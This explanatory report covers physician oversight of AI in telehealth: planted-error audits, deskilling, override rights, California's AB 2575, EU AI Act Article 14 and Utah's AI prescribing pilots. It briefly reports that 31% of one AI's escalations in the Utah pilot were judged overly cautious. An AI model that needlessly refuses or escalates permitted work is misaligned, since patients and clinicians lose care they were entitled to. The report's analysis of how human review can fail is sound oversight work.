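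A physician who reviews 160 cases a day handles 3,200 in a month of 20 working days. If 1% of them contain planted errors, she spends about an hour and a half that month reviewing those 32 cases. Suppose she catches the errors in 21 of them, or 66%. Her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 80%, so one month's result is a poor basis for disciplining or praising her. Ten physicians with the same result would give a combined range of about 60% to 71%, which is narrow enough to set *d* for the service.

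Planting errors also changes the detection rate it is meant to measure. If one real draft in 400 has a serious error and one in 100 has a planted one, physicians see an error in about one case in 80, five times as often as without planting. They are likely to catch more real errors as a result, but the measured rate would no longer apply if the company stopped planting errors.

Physicians may also recognize the tests. A planted patient can't answer calls or messages, so a physician who messages her about a fever will guess that the case is a test. When a physician asks a relevant question, the software should count the error as caught and then reveal the test. The company should also tell physicians in advance that it plants errors, since they may otherwise see the practice as a trap and treat every odd case as a test.

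### Loss of skill and practice without AI

To catch an omission, a physician must know what a careful interview would have covered. She may gradually lose that knowledge if she reads AI interviews all day and no longer conducts her own. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI marks possible polyps on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. It compares 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

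Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards the figure was 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

The study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's article that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 once those with AI are included. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas for that reason alone. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The overall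 detection rate was also low, at 25.7% compared with a US target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American doctors.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. In a letter responding to the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly describe a shift of attention towards tasks that the AI doesn't perform. They consider this harmless as long as doctors keep the abilities they need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. In reply, the Polish team called its work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

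A later Norwegian study did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, neither group's results after AI differed clearly from its results before. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

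Unlike the Polish study, the Norwegian study counted larger polyps instead of adenomas, and it tested doctors after they had given up AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced doctors' results are also compatible with a modest decline, since their odds of finding a polyp could have been up to 24% lower. Training with AI may help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better quality measures in the later work of doctors who had learned with AI, but it included only six doctors.

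A telehealth physician who sees AI drafts on most days and works without them on others is in conditions closer to those of the Polish study. However, spotting a polyp is a different skill from thinking of a question that nobody asked, so neither study can show how quickly a reviewer's skill would fade, if it fades at all.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off and separate measurements of performance with and without it. In telehealth, each physician could spend half a day a month interviewing and diagnosing patients herself. This would take 2.5% of her working time, though she would still be treating patients. Time without AI may not be enough, because nearly half of the Polish examinations after AI was introduced were done without it, and the detection rate in those examinations still fell. The sessions should therefore include feedback, such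 as a colleague checking which important questions the physician missed.

### Signals of rubber-stamping

Review software can log how each physician works. Holland & Knight sees AB 1979 and Utah's pilots as signs that regulators want documented, independent judgment, so these logs may become evidence for or against the company. Any of the usual signals can make a physician's judgment look more or less independent than it was.

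| Signal | Worrying pattern | Innocent explanation | How a careless reviewer can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval time | Approvals that take less time than reading the note | A run of simple renewals | She leaves cases open while doing something else |
| Edit rate | Almost no changes in hundreds of cases | The drafts are good | She changes a word here and there |
| Transcript opened | She rarely opens it | The note already quotes the key answers | She opens it and closes it again |
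| Planted errors caught | She misses most of them | There were too few tests | She recognizes the tests |

Suppose one physician spends 40 seconds on each case, opens one transcript in ten and catches 24 of 32 planted errors. Another spends 170 seconds, opens every transcript and catches 12. The first is probably the better reviewer because she catches twice as many planted errors, even though the second looks better on approval time and transcript openings. The first may know which lines of a note tend to be wrong and go straight to them. Her speed is still a concern if the planted errors cover only the kinds of mistake she looks for.

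An edit rate means little until the company compares it with the number of drafts that need changing. In the Cedars-Sinai study, reviewers rated 2.8% of the AI's recommendations potentially harmful. If a telehealth service had the same rate, a physician who approved 500 drafts without a change would probably have let through about 14 potentially harmful ones. If the AI were much better, approving all 500 unchanged could be correct.

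Approval times are most informative when they are too short for even an experienced physician to have read every case, such as twenty approvals in one minute. For less extreme patterns, the company should have a colleague re-review some of the physician's cases before drawing conclusions. If the company ties pay directly to approval times or how often physicians open transcripts, physicians will improve those numbers without necessarily reading more.

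### The objection that the time saving disappears

Companies adopt AI largely to save physicians' time, and every measure here uses some of it. For a physician who spends three minutes a case, the daily cost would be roughly as follows:

- 16 minutes to record a first view in one case in ten
- 4 minutes for written reasons in one case in 20
- 5 minutes for planted errors in 1% of cases
- 12 minutes for half a day a month without AI

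The total is 37 minutes, or about 8% of the day, which leaves time for 148 real cases instead of 160. In Vedadi and colleagues' study, a physician could review about 17 g-AMIE cases in the time of ten full consultations. An 8% loss would reduce that to about 15, so the physician would keep most of the time saved.

Evidence from outside diagnosis also suggests that working carefully with AI can save time. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a randomized study in which people working with AI screened cancer patients' records for clinical trials as accurately as people without AI, and in substantially less time. The evidence on diagnosis is less encouraging. In Goh and colleagues' trial, the language model saved physicians only 46 seconds a case, which could have been due to chance.

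The objection is much stronger for a company that planned on 960 reviews a day. Meaningful review would cut that number by about 85%, mostly because reading the file takes time. Some outputs may carry too little risk to justify paying for three minutes of a physician's time. Where the law allows it, the company should release those without sign-off and check a sample afterwards. A 30-second approval would give the patient little more protection than this, and would put a physician's name on a decision she didn't have time to make.

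## When a physician may overrule the system, and when the system may stop the physician

A physician may depart from any AI output when her professional judgment calls for it, and must do so when following it would breach the standard of care. The software may warn her, prompt her for a reason or hold an order until a colleague reviews it, but a licensed person should always make the final decision.

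The default rule that a physician may overrule the system follows from licensing law. She holds the license, so she answers for the treatment whatever the software proposed. California's AB 1979 protects her independent judgment, and National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) reports that other states also leave professional judgment with the provider when AI is used. Even California Hospital Association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026), a set of talking points against a bill on overriding AI, describes clinicians as having full authority over care decisions.

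The conditions under which a physician may override the system are less settled. An April 2026 draft of California's AB 2575 would have required clinics to tell workers that they could override an output when this was "appropriate for the patient" or necessary to comply with the law, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences. A later draft allowed an override only when necessary to meet the standard of care or comply with the law. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026) shows that the legislature struck out that wording too in June.

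The April wording is the better default. Two antibiotics can both be acceptable for the same bladder infection, and under the narrower wording a physician would have no clear right to choose the one the system did not recommend.

When a physician overrules the system, her choice must still meet the standard of care. If she replaces nitrofurantoin with ciprofloxacin out of habit, she has probably made the treatment worse. In 2016 the FDA advised against using ciprofloxacin and related drugs for uncomplicated urinary infections when the patient has other options, because these drugs can cause serious side effects.

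### Grounds for an override

A physician has the clearest grounds for overruling the AI when the physician knows a relevant fact that the AI lacked. The woman with burning urination may mention in a follow-up message that her period is late, or the physician may know that a local laboratory has been finding resistant bacteria. The AI's reasoning could be sound given the information it had and still lead to the wrong treatment.

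Findings can also contradict each other. If the note records no flank pain but the patient wrote that her back was sore, the physician should ask her about it before approving anything. A contradiction justifies withholding the draft, but it doesn't establish that the opposite diagnosis is right.

A physician can't infer a patient's preferences from the diagnosis. This patient might have vomited on nitrofurantoin before, want a single-dose drug, or prefer to wait for a urine culture. The physician can accommodate any of these if the alternative is safe, but doesn't have to prescribe an unsuitable drug because the patient prefers it. A competent patient may also refuse treatment altogether.

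Sometimes the best option is outside the AI's permitted list. If a service lets its AI choose only nitrofurantoin, the physician can still prescribe another drug or send the patient for an examination, and the review screen should let her do so without leaving the case.

A plan may also not fit the diagnosis. For example, a draft might list a kidney infection as likely and then propose nitrofurantoin, which works poorly against kidney infections. A physician can spot this without new information, but only if she reads the assessment and the plan together.

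Milder disagreements are about emphasis. An emergency physician at Kaiser Permanente told Capitol Weekly, in *AB 2575*, that the diagnostic suggestions in an AI note-taking tool sometimes gave minor symptoms almost as much weight as major ones, and that the physician often wanted to delete much of the text. Deleting text is an override if the deletion changes the diagnosis or treatment. Other deletions are ordinary editing, and counting them as overrides would make the AI look worse than it is.

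### An override, step by step

1. **Change or reject the output.** The physician can edit a wrong dose. If she doubts the diagnosis, she should reject the whole draft, because the plan and the patient's message depend on it. A change of drug has to appear in the note, the message and the prescription.
2. **Record the reason.** One specific line is enough, such as "Period a week late; pregnancy test before antibiotic." The software should keep the AI's original output beside the final version, so that a later reader can see what changed.
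3. **Tell the patient.** A patient who never saw the draft needs only the decision and the reason for it. If the AI has already given her a diagnosis or advice, the physician should explicitly withdraw it. Otherwise, the patient has two conflicting messages and may follow the first.
4. **Correct anything already sent to a pharmacy.** Changing the chart does not cancel a prescription. Allen and Sequist (2012), in *Pharmacy Dispensing of Electronically Discontinued Medications*, found that pharmacies went on to dispense about 1.5% of the drugs that clinicians had discontinued in the electronic record. Electronic cancellation messages help, but for a dangerous drug the physician or her staff should also phone the pharmacy.
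5. **Send the case to quality review.** The reviewer should classify it as an AI error, missing information, a patient's preference or a difference of opinion. The reviewer should also be free to conclude that the physician was wrong.

If a physician's override reveals that the interview had no question about fever, the company should look for every other patient who went through the same version, because those patients may already be taking the wrong drug.

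### The bladder infection case before and after release

Suppose first that the service requires approval before release. The physician opens the woman's case, sees a draft prescription for nitrofurantoin and the entry "pregnancy: not asked", and sends her a question. The woman replies that her period is a week late.

The physician rejects the draft and asks the patient to take a pregnancy test that day. If the test is positive, the physician orders a urine culture and reconsiders the treatment. She might choose nitrofurantoin after all, since the study of first-trimester antibiotics found no increase in malformations with it. The override would still be useful, because she would have chosen the drug knowing that the patient was pregnant.

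Now suppose that a state waiver lets the AI prescribe first and a physician review the case later. This time the chart lists fever as "not asked". The AI sends the prescription at 9 a.m., the woman collects it at noon, and the physician opens the chart at 5 p.m.

The physician should call the patient first. The patient has had a temperature of 101.5 °F since lunch, and her side hurts. The physician tells her that nitrofurantoin may not treat this infection, arranges an examination and a urine culture for that evening, and calls the clinic that will see her. Canceling the prescription achieves little now that the patient has the tablets, but the pharmacist needs to know about the change because a second antibiotic could otherwise look like a duplicate. The record should show when the AI prescribed, when the physician intervened, and how many doses the patient had taken.

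A physician needs a stronger reason to override the system after a treatment plan is released than before. If she prefers another suitable drug, she can change it before release with almost no disruption, but changing it on the second day of a five-day course means another trip for the patient, who may be left unsure which tablets to take. If the drug is safe and the patient is improving, the physician should usually leave the prescription alone and note the disagreement for quality review.

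### How often overrides are wrong

The largest body of evidence on overrides comes from medication alerts, the warnings about allergies, interactions and doses that prescribing software has shown for decades. Physicians dismiss most of them. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 alerts and had reviewers judge a sample of the overrides. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2018) repeated the study for hospital patients in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*.

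| | Outpatients | Inpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 52.6% | 73.3% |
| Overrides judged appropriate | 53% | About 60% |
| Appropriate overrides of allergy alerts | 92% | 96.5% |
| Appropriate overrides of kidney-related alerts | 12% | 2.2% |

The inpatient figure of 73.3% covers only alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. Among outpatients, physicians overrode about 53 of every 100 alerts, and roughly 25 of those overrides were inappropriate.

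The bottom two rows are more useful than the averages. Allergy lists contain many old or mistaken entries, and a physician who has talked to the patient often knows better than the list. Kidney alerts draw on a laboratory result that the physician may not have looked at. A company should therefore set its override policy for each kind of warning according to how good its physicians are at overruling it.

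Harm also follows inappropriate overrides more often than appropriate ones. Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) reviewed 2,448 overrides in intensive care for *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* and judged 81.6% appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

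These alerts followed simple rules, and many were trivial, so physicians learned to dismiss them. An AI that drafts a whole treatment plan is a different tool, so physicians might override it far less often. But clinicians also worsen or ignore good AI advice, as the g-AMIE reviewers and Penda Health's clinical officers sometimes did.

### The argument that a more accurate system should bind the physician

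If an AI is right more often than a physician, letting the physician overrule it seems likely to harm patients. This argument predates modern AI. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behavior with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They clearly beat the experts in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clearly lost in 6% to 16%.

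The usual argument for letting physicians overrule the system comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in the 1950s imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But Meehl opposed unrestricted overrides because he thought clinicians saw such exceptions far too often.

Suppose the AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the physician, working alone, in 900. In 85 cases only the AI is right, in 35 only the physician is, and in 15 both make the same mistake, so they disagree in 120 cases.

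| Rule | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| The physician's view always prevails | 100 |
| The AI's view always prevails | 50 |
| The physician overrides 30 times and is right in 24 | 32 |
| The physician overrides 30 times, choosing disagreements at random | About 62 |

In this example, binding the physician to the AI produces half as many errors as always following her, and allowing a few well-chosen overrides produces fewer still. Overrides help on average if she is right more than half the time when she uses them, even though she is right in only 29% of all her disagreements with the AI. A binding system is therefore justified only if the AI is more accurate than physicians and they can't tell which disagreements to act on.

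That assumption is too strong. The physicians in the dermatology experiment had some ability to tell whether the system was right, though they also kept many wrong answers, which supports Meehl's worry. A company can measure this ability by giving physicians some drafts with planted errors and others known to be correct.

The argument also assumes that the AI and the physician have the same information. In most of Grove and colleagues' comparisons, the formula and the expert had similar data, but a telehealth physician can call the patient and learn about the late period. If the service gives the physician no way to ask, she loses that advantage, and her overrides are more likely to be guesses.

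A further assumption, that every mistake does equal harm, does not hold here. The scale used for the sign-off threshold assigns 1 point of harm to an unnecessary clinic visit and 100 to an untreated kidney infection that leads to hospital. On this scale, a physician is justified in overriding the AI to have the patient examined even if she is right only about once in 100 times. But if she prescribes despite a safety warning, and a correct override saves the patient 5 points of inconvenience while a wrong one does 100 points of harm, she needs to be right more than 95% of the time.

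Finally, the AI has to stay as accurate as it was in testing. A software update or a new group of patients can make it less accurate, and physicians' overrides are one way a company finds out. If physicians could not override the AI, the company would lose that signal when it needed it.

For narrow, well-tested outputs, some of these assumptions may hold, and physicians who freely overrule the AI will then do harm. This is a good reason to make certain overrides harder but a weak one for forbidding them, because the AI can still, in rare cases, lack a fact that is obvious to the physician.

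### Second opinions and delays

In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) describe a randomized hospital trial with 1,981 clinicians. The software blocked almost all attempts to order the blood thinner warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic often used for urinary infections. The combination can cause serious bleeding.

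With the block in place, clinicians gave up the order after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block, though aimed at a real danger, delayed treatment that four patients needed. Two were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

A second clinician's opinion is a better safeguard for most serious warnings. A physician who wants to prescribe despite a severe allergy or pregnancy warning asks a pharmacist or another physician to review the case first. The colleague should see the patient's answers and the warning before reading the first physician's reason, or she may anchor on it. If a physician reviews 160 cases a day, 5% of them have serious warnings, and the physician wants to override half of those, the colleague has four cases to check, which takes 12 minutes at three minutes each.

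If the physician and the system disagree, a medical director can decide, or the treating physician can proceed and record the objection. Either way, a licensed person makes the decision. Physicians should also write the rule on which overrides need permission, since a management company that wrote it could violate the ban on the corporate practice of medicine.

A short delay is less disruptive than blocking the physician outright. The software might hold an override of a dose warning for ten minutes and then prompt the physician to confirm it. This could catch slips, such as a misplaced decimal point, but a physician who is confidently wrong will still confirm the override. There seems to be little evidence on how well such delays work in telehealth.

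Neither rule should apply when the physician is more cautious than the AI. If the AI advises a patient to wait and the physician wants to send her to an emergency department, a second opinion only delays her care. Both rules need a bypass for emergencies and a time limit, after which the treating physician decides alone. Physicians never had complete freedom, since a pharmacist outside the service can refuse to fill a prescription she considers unsafe.

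### California's AB 2575

A right to override is worth little if the physician can lose her job for using it. Assembly Member Liz Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February 2026 after hearing from nurses and other workers whose managers expected them to follow AI outputs. She told Capitol Weekly that the workers were in a "double bind" because they risked blame for following a wrong output and retaliation for overriding it.

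The final text of the bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker who provides direct patient care "based solely on" her override of an AI output or her reliance on one. She would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow her employer's written policies, except any policy that required her to accept the AI's output or forbade her to override it. Workers could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, who could have investigated, ordered temporary relief, issued citations and sued.

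The bill's other main rule would have limited how companies could defend themselves in lawsuits over harm. Under AB 2575, companies that developed, modified, selected or deployed a clinical decision support system could not have argued that a clinician's failure to override it was a *superseding cause*. This is a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the injury, which frees the defendant from liability. The companies could still have argued that the clinician shared the fault, or that they themselves had taken reasonable precautions, such as clear warnings about the system's limits. The rule would not have applied to malpractice suits against the licensed professionals who provided the care.

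The California Nurses Association and the California Labor Federation sponsored the bill, and Consumer Watchdog and Health Access California supported it. The nurses' president, Sandy Reding, argued in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that nurses catch errors that would otherwise reach patients. The opponents that the California Board of Behavioral Sciences listed in April included hospitals, health plans, Kaiser Permanente, the advocacy arm of the American Telemedicine Association, and the California Medical Association, which represents physicians.

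Opponents of AB 2575 mainly objected that it would protect bad overrides. In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition letter of August 18, they warned that a hospital could face liability for responding to a clinician's error with peer review or discipline. Ortega replied that clinicians would still have to follow the standard of care.

Later amendments partly addressed this objection. The final text let the Labor Commissioner consider other reasons for discipline, including a failure to meet the standard of care. A hospital could therefore have disciplined a physician for giving a drug to a patient with a known allergy, even if she had overridden an AI warning. But the hospital might have had to defend the discipline before the Commissioner, which could have made some hospitals reluctant to impose it.

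LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) records that the bill received 18 of the 21 votes it needed in the Senate on August 28, with 10 senators opposed and 12 not voting. The Senate agreed to reconsider, amended the bill that day and passed it on August 31. The Assembly approved the changes 51 to 16.

Newsom vetoed it on September 30. According to Holland & Knight, he considered the "solely" standard impractical and objected that the Labor Commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge clinical care. He praised the bill's aims and asked the legislature to return to them. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions had pushed for nine AI bills, and that this was one of two that failed. An earlier bill on health technology and workers' rights, AB 858, was also vetoed in September 2022 (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2022).

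The objection to "solely" has merit. An employer that dislikes a physician's overrides can usually cite something else as well, such as her speed, which makes the protection hard to use. Replacing "solely" with "partly" would help her, but it would also expose employers to more challenges when they discipline bad overrides in good faith. The second objection is weaker on paper, because the final text excused the Commissioner from deciding whether a worker had met the standard of care. In practice, the Commissioner would find it difficult to tell whether "poor care" was the real reason for a dismissal without some view of the care.

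The bill might have done little for telehealth physicians anyway. Its ban on retaliation applied to employers, and many of these physicians work as contractors. A physician who approves drafts without speaking to patients might also have had to argue that she provided "direct patient care".

Physicians have some protection without AB 2575. Section 2056 of California's Business and Professions Code makes it contrary to public policy to end a physician's employment or contract principally because she advocated medically appropriate care. Such advocacy can include protesting a policy that she reasonably believes impairs her care. A physician who objects in writing to an order to accept AI drafts fits this description well, but one who quietly rejects 30 drafts a day and then loses her shifts has a harder case.

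From July 2027, another new California law, SB 947, will stop employers from disciplining or dismissing a worker based on software output alone. An employer would not be able to discipline or dismiss a physician for a high override rate on a dashboard without other evidence, such as a colleague's review of her cases.

A telehealth company can promise physicians more protection than the law requires. Its contracts could bar any penalty, including a loss of shifts, for an override made in good faith. They could also send suspected bad overrides to peer review by physicians, so that a labor official would not have to judge medical decisions.

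### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, decide not to use the system in a particular case, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

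Article 14 requires the *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design it for human oversight. Article 26 requires a clinic that uses the system, called a *deployer*, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider would be responsible for a review screen without a working reject button. A clinic that forbade its physicians to press the button would be denying them the authority that Article 26 requires.

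Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems. Diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale, and the EU requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. It does not apply to an American telehealth company with no European patients or users, but it does apply to one that offers its AI in the EU.

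These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices. For the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, they start on December 2, 2027, so an emergency triage system on that list could face them eight months before a diagnostic device. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the new dates apply to deployers as well as providers.

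The Act's requirements for medical devices may still change. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes a provisional deal from May that would let the European Commission limit them where medical device law already has similar requirements. According to The Legal 500, the high-risk rules apply to a system placed on the market before its deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with an exception for systems meant for public authorities. A private clinic could therefore still be using diagnostic software in 2029 that never had to meet Article 14.

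## From reviewing every case to reviewing a sample

A physician can override only the outputs she sees. Before a company stops having physicians approve every prescription and has them review only a sample, it therefore needs evidence that its AI rarely makes serious errors. Utah's agreements with AI companies specify how much evidence the state wants.

The Utah pilots reduce supervision in three phases: approval before release, review of every case after release, and review of a sample. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a company that misses a benchmark does not advance to the next phase, however long its pilot has been running.

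### The terms of four pilots

Press accounts of the pilots conflict, so the terms below come mainly from Doctronic's signed agreement and the state's summaries. The terms for August AI, which will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic does, come from Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health | August AI |
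|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Renewals from a list of about 190 drugs | Renewals of psychiatric maintenance drugs | First prescriptions and refills of acne creams and gels | Renewals of maintenance drugs for stable adults |
| Main exclusions | Controlled substances, new drugs, changes of treatment | The same, plus antipsychotics | Patients under 18, severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding, all oral drugs | Controlled substances, new drugs, changes of dose |
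| Approval before release | First 250 patients, since amended to 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, with two physicians for each prescription | Every renewal in the first phase |
| Review after release | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month | The next 1,000 requests, then a random monthly sample | Weekly review for 500 patients, then at least 10% a month | In later phases |
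| Concordance required | Measured, but the agreement sets no figure | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops | Benchmarks set in its agreement |
| Who permits the next phase | The Office | Not named in the state's summary | State regulators, in writing | State regulators, in writing |

Some of the confusion about Doctronic arose because its terms changed. The agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed in October 2025 counted the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they took. Medical Economics (2026) and the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead reported 250 renewals in each drug class. The Office has since amended the agreement to a very similar rule, under which each medication group advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the Office's permission.

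The amendment is an improvement. With about 190 drugs on the list, 250 patients would have provided little more than one renewal per drug on average. The AI could have started renewing blood thinners alone after physicians had reviewed many blood pressure renewals but hardly any for blood thinners. The agreement's drug list uses about nine broad classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health drugs. If those are the groups, physicians will have to approve about 2,250 prescriptions before the last group leaves the first phase.

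Accounts of Nolla's acne pilot also differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the source of the table's figures of 100 and 500 patients, describes approval by one physician, then daily reviews, then a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires approval by two independent physicians, then weekly reviews, then a monthly sample. It also wants Nolla to meet its benchmarks over "hundreds of cases" before the AI prescribes alone. The first 100 patients could provide that many cases only if many of them needed several prescriptions.

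Regulators must approve in writing each new phase of all three pilots that Utah added in October, according to the French article *L'Utah va devenir le premier État à autoriser l'IA*. The third pilot, Expect Fitness, uses AI to draft pelvic floor exercise plans, which physical therapists check at first.

### Results and status in December 2026

Only Doctronic's pilot appears to have produced published results. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the state's figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians thought 69% of those escalations were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious.

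For 100 typical requests, the results would look like this, if an overly cautious escalation is one the physician would simply have renewed:

| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 66 | 6 |
| AI escalates | 9 | 19 |

The six cases at the top right matter most for the next phase. A physician who must approve a prescription before its release can ask for the lab result first, but under later review, those six patients would collect their drugs before anyone asked for it.

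Most of these disagreements were probably minor. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that Doctronic had rated the disagreements up to then as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk, and that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the Office judged that existing safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

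Still, 91% agreement would not be enough for Nolla or Legion to advance. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to measure concordance but sets no pass mark, so the Office could let Doctronic advance with a result that would stop the other two. The comparison is a little unfair to Doctronic, because a physician who wants a lab result may not think the renewal is wrong. But the state should decide how to count such cases before it compares a company's result with a benchmark.

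Doctronic was still in its first phase when the state published these updates, and no public account appears to show that any medication group has advanced since. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026. It required the Office to decide on any extension before then, but no decision appears to have become public by early December. Without an extension, Utah's ordinary licensing rules apply to Doctronic again.

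Legion's current phase is also unclear. Nolla's pilot runs until October 5, 2027. ASCO AI in Oncology dates the pilot's launch to September 2026, but according to the French article, none of the three new pilots was running in early October. August AI and Expect Fitness had not started by October 8.

### What 250 cases without a serious error can prove

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The AI's true error rate could be zero, or it could be higher and the company was lucky. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is

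$$(1-p)^n$$

Statisticians usually treat a rate as compatible with the result if this chance is at least 5%. For 250 cases, the highest such rate is about 1.2%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation.

| Cases reviewed, none with a serious error | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The 1.2% limit is just above the 1.1% threshold from the earlier sign-off calculation for a 100-point error. Doctronic's and Legion's first phases therefore end slightly too early to show that review before release is no longer worthwhile for errors that serious. Nolla's first 100 patients leave much more doubt, but acne creams and gels can do less harm than most of the drugs on Doctronic's list, so a higher limit may be acceptable.

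Most of the evidence comes from the second phase, which puts patients at risk. If the true rate of seriously wrong prescriptions were 1.2%, about 12 of the next 1,000 patients would receive one before a physician looked at it. Prompt review would help some of them. In its reply to the state medical board, Utah promises review soon after Doctronic issues a prescription, but Doctronic's agreement sets no deadline.

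All these limits assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice 65% of them, the value used earlier for the dermatology experiment, then finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a true serious error rate of about 1.8%.

Concordance benchmarks have the same uncertainty. To exceed 98% agreement over 250 requests, Legion's AI can disagree with physicians at most four times. If it disagrees exactly four times, its long-run disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 4%. An AI with a long-run agreement rate of 97% has about a 13% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 99% has about an 11% chance of failing. The test is reasonable, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 98% from 97%.

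Nolla's rule of no missed hard stops is a weak test at first, because only patients who have a hard stop test it. Suppose five of the first 100 patients are pregnant or have another excluded condition, and the AI catches all five. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. Nolla could get much better evidence from simulated patients, at no risk to anyone. If the AI caught the hard stop in each of 60 realistic test cases, the upper limit on the miss rate would fall to about 5%.

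### What a 10% sample finds

Suppose an AI in its final phase renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month, seven of them dangerous, and physicians review a random 10%. Each dangerous renewal has a 90% chance of escaping the sample. The chance that at least one is included is

$$1-0.9^7 \approx 52\%$$

The physicians are therefore nearly as likely to see none of the dangerous renewals as to see at least one. There would have to be 22 dangerous renewals that month for the sample to have a 90% chance of including one or more. With a 5% sample, the minimum in Doctronic's agreement, the chance of including at least one of the seven falls to 30%, and there would have to be 45 dangerous renewals for the chance to reach 90%.

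A physician also has to recognize the problem when she opens the case. If she does so 65% of the time, the chance that she will catch at least one of the seven dangerous renewals in a 10% sample falls from 52% to 38%.

Sampling is much better at catching faults that affect many patients than rare ones. If a software change removed the question about fever from every bladder infection visit, every such case in the sample would have the same gap, and somebody would probably notice within a month. But a dangerous combination of two uncommon drugs might appear three times a year and never enter the sample.

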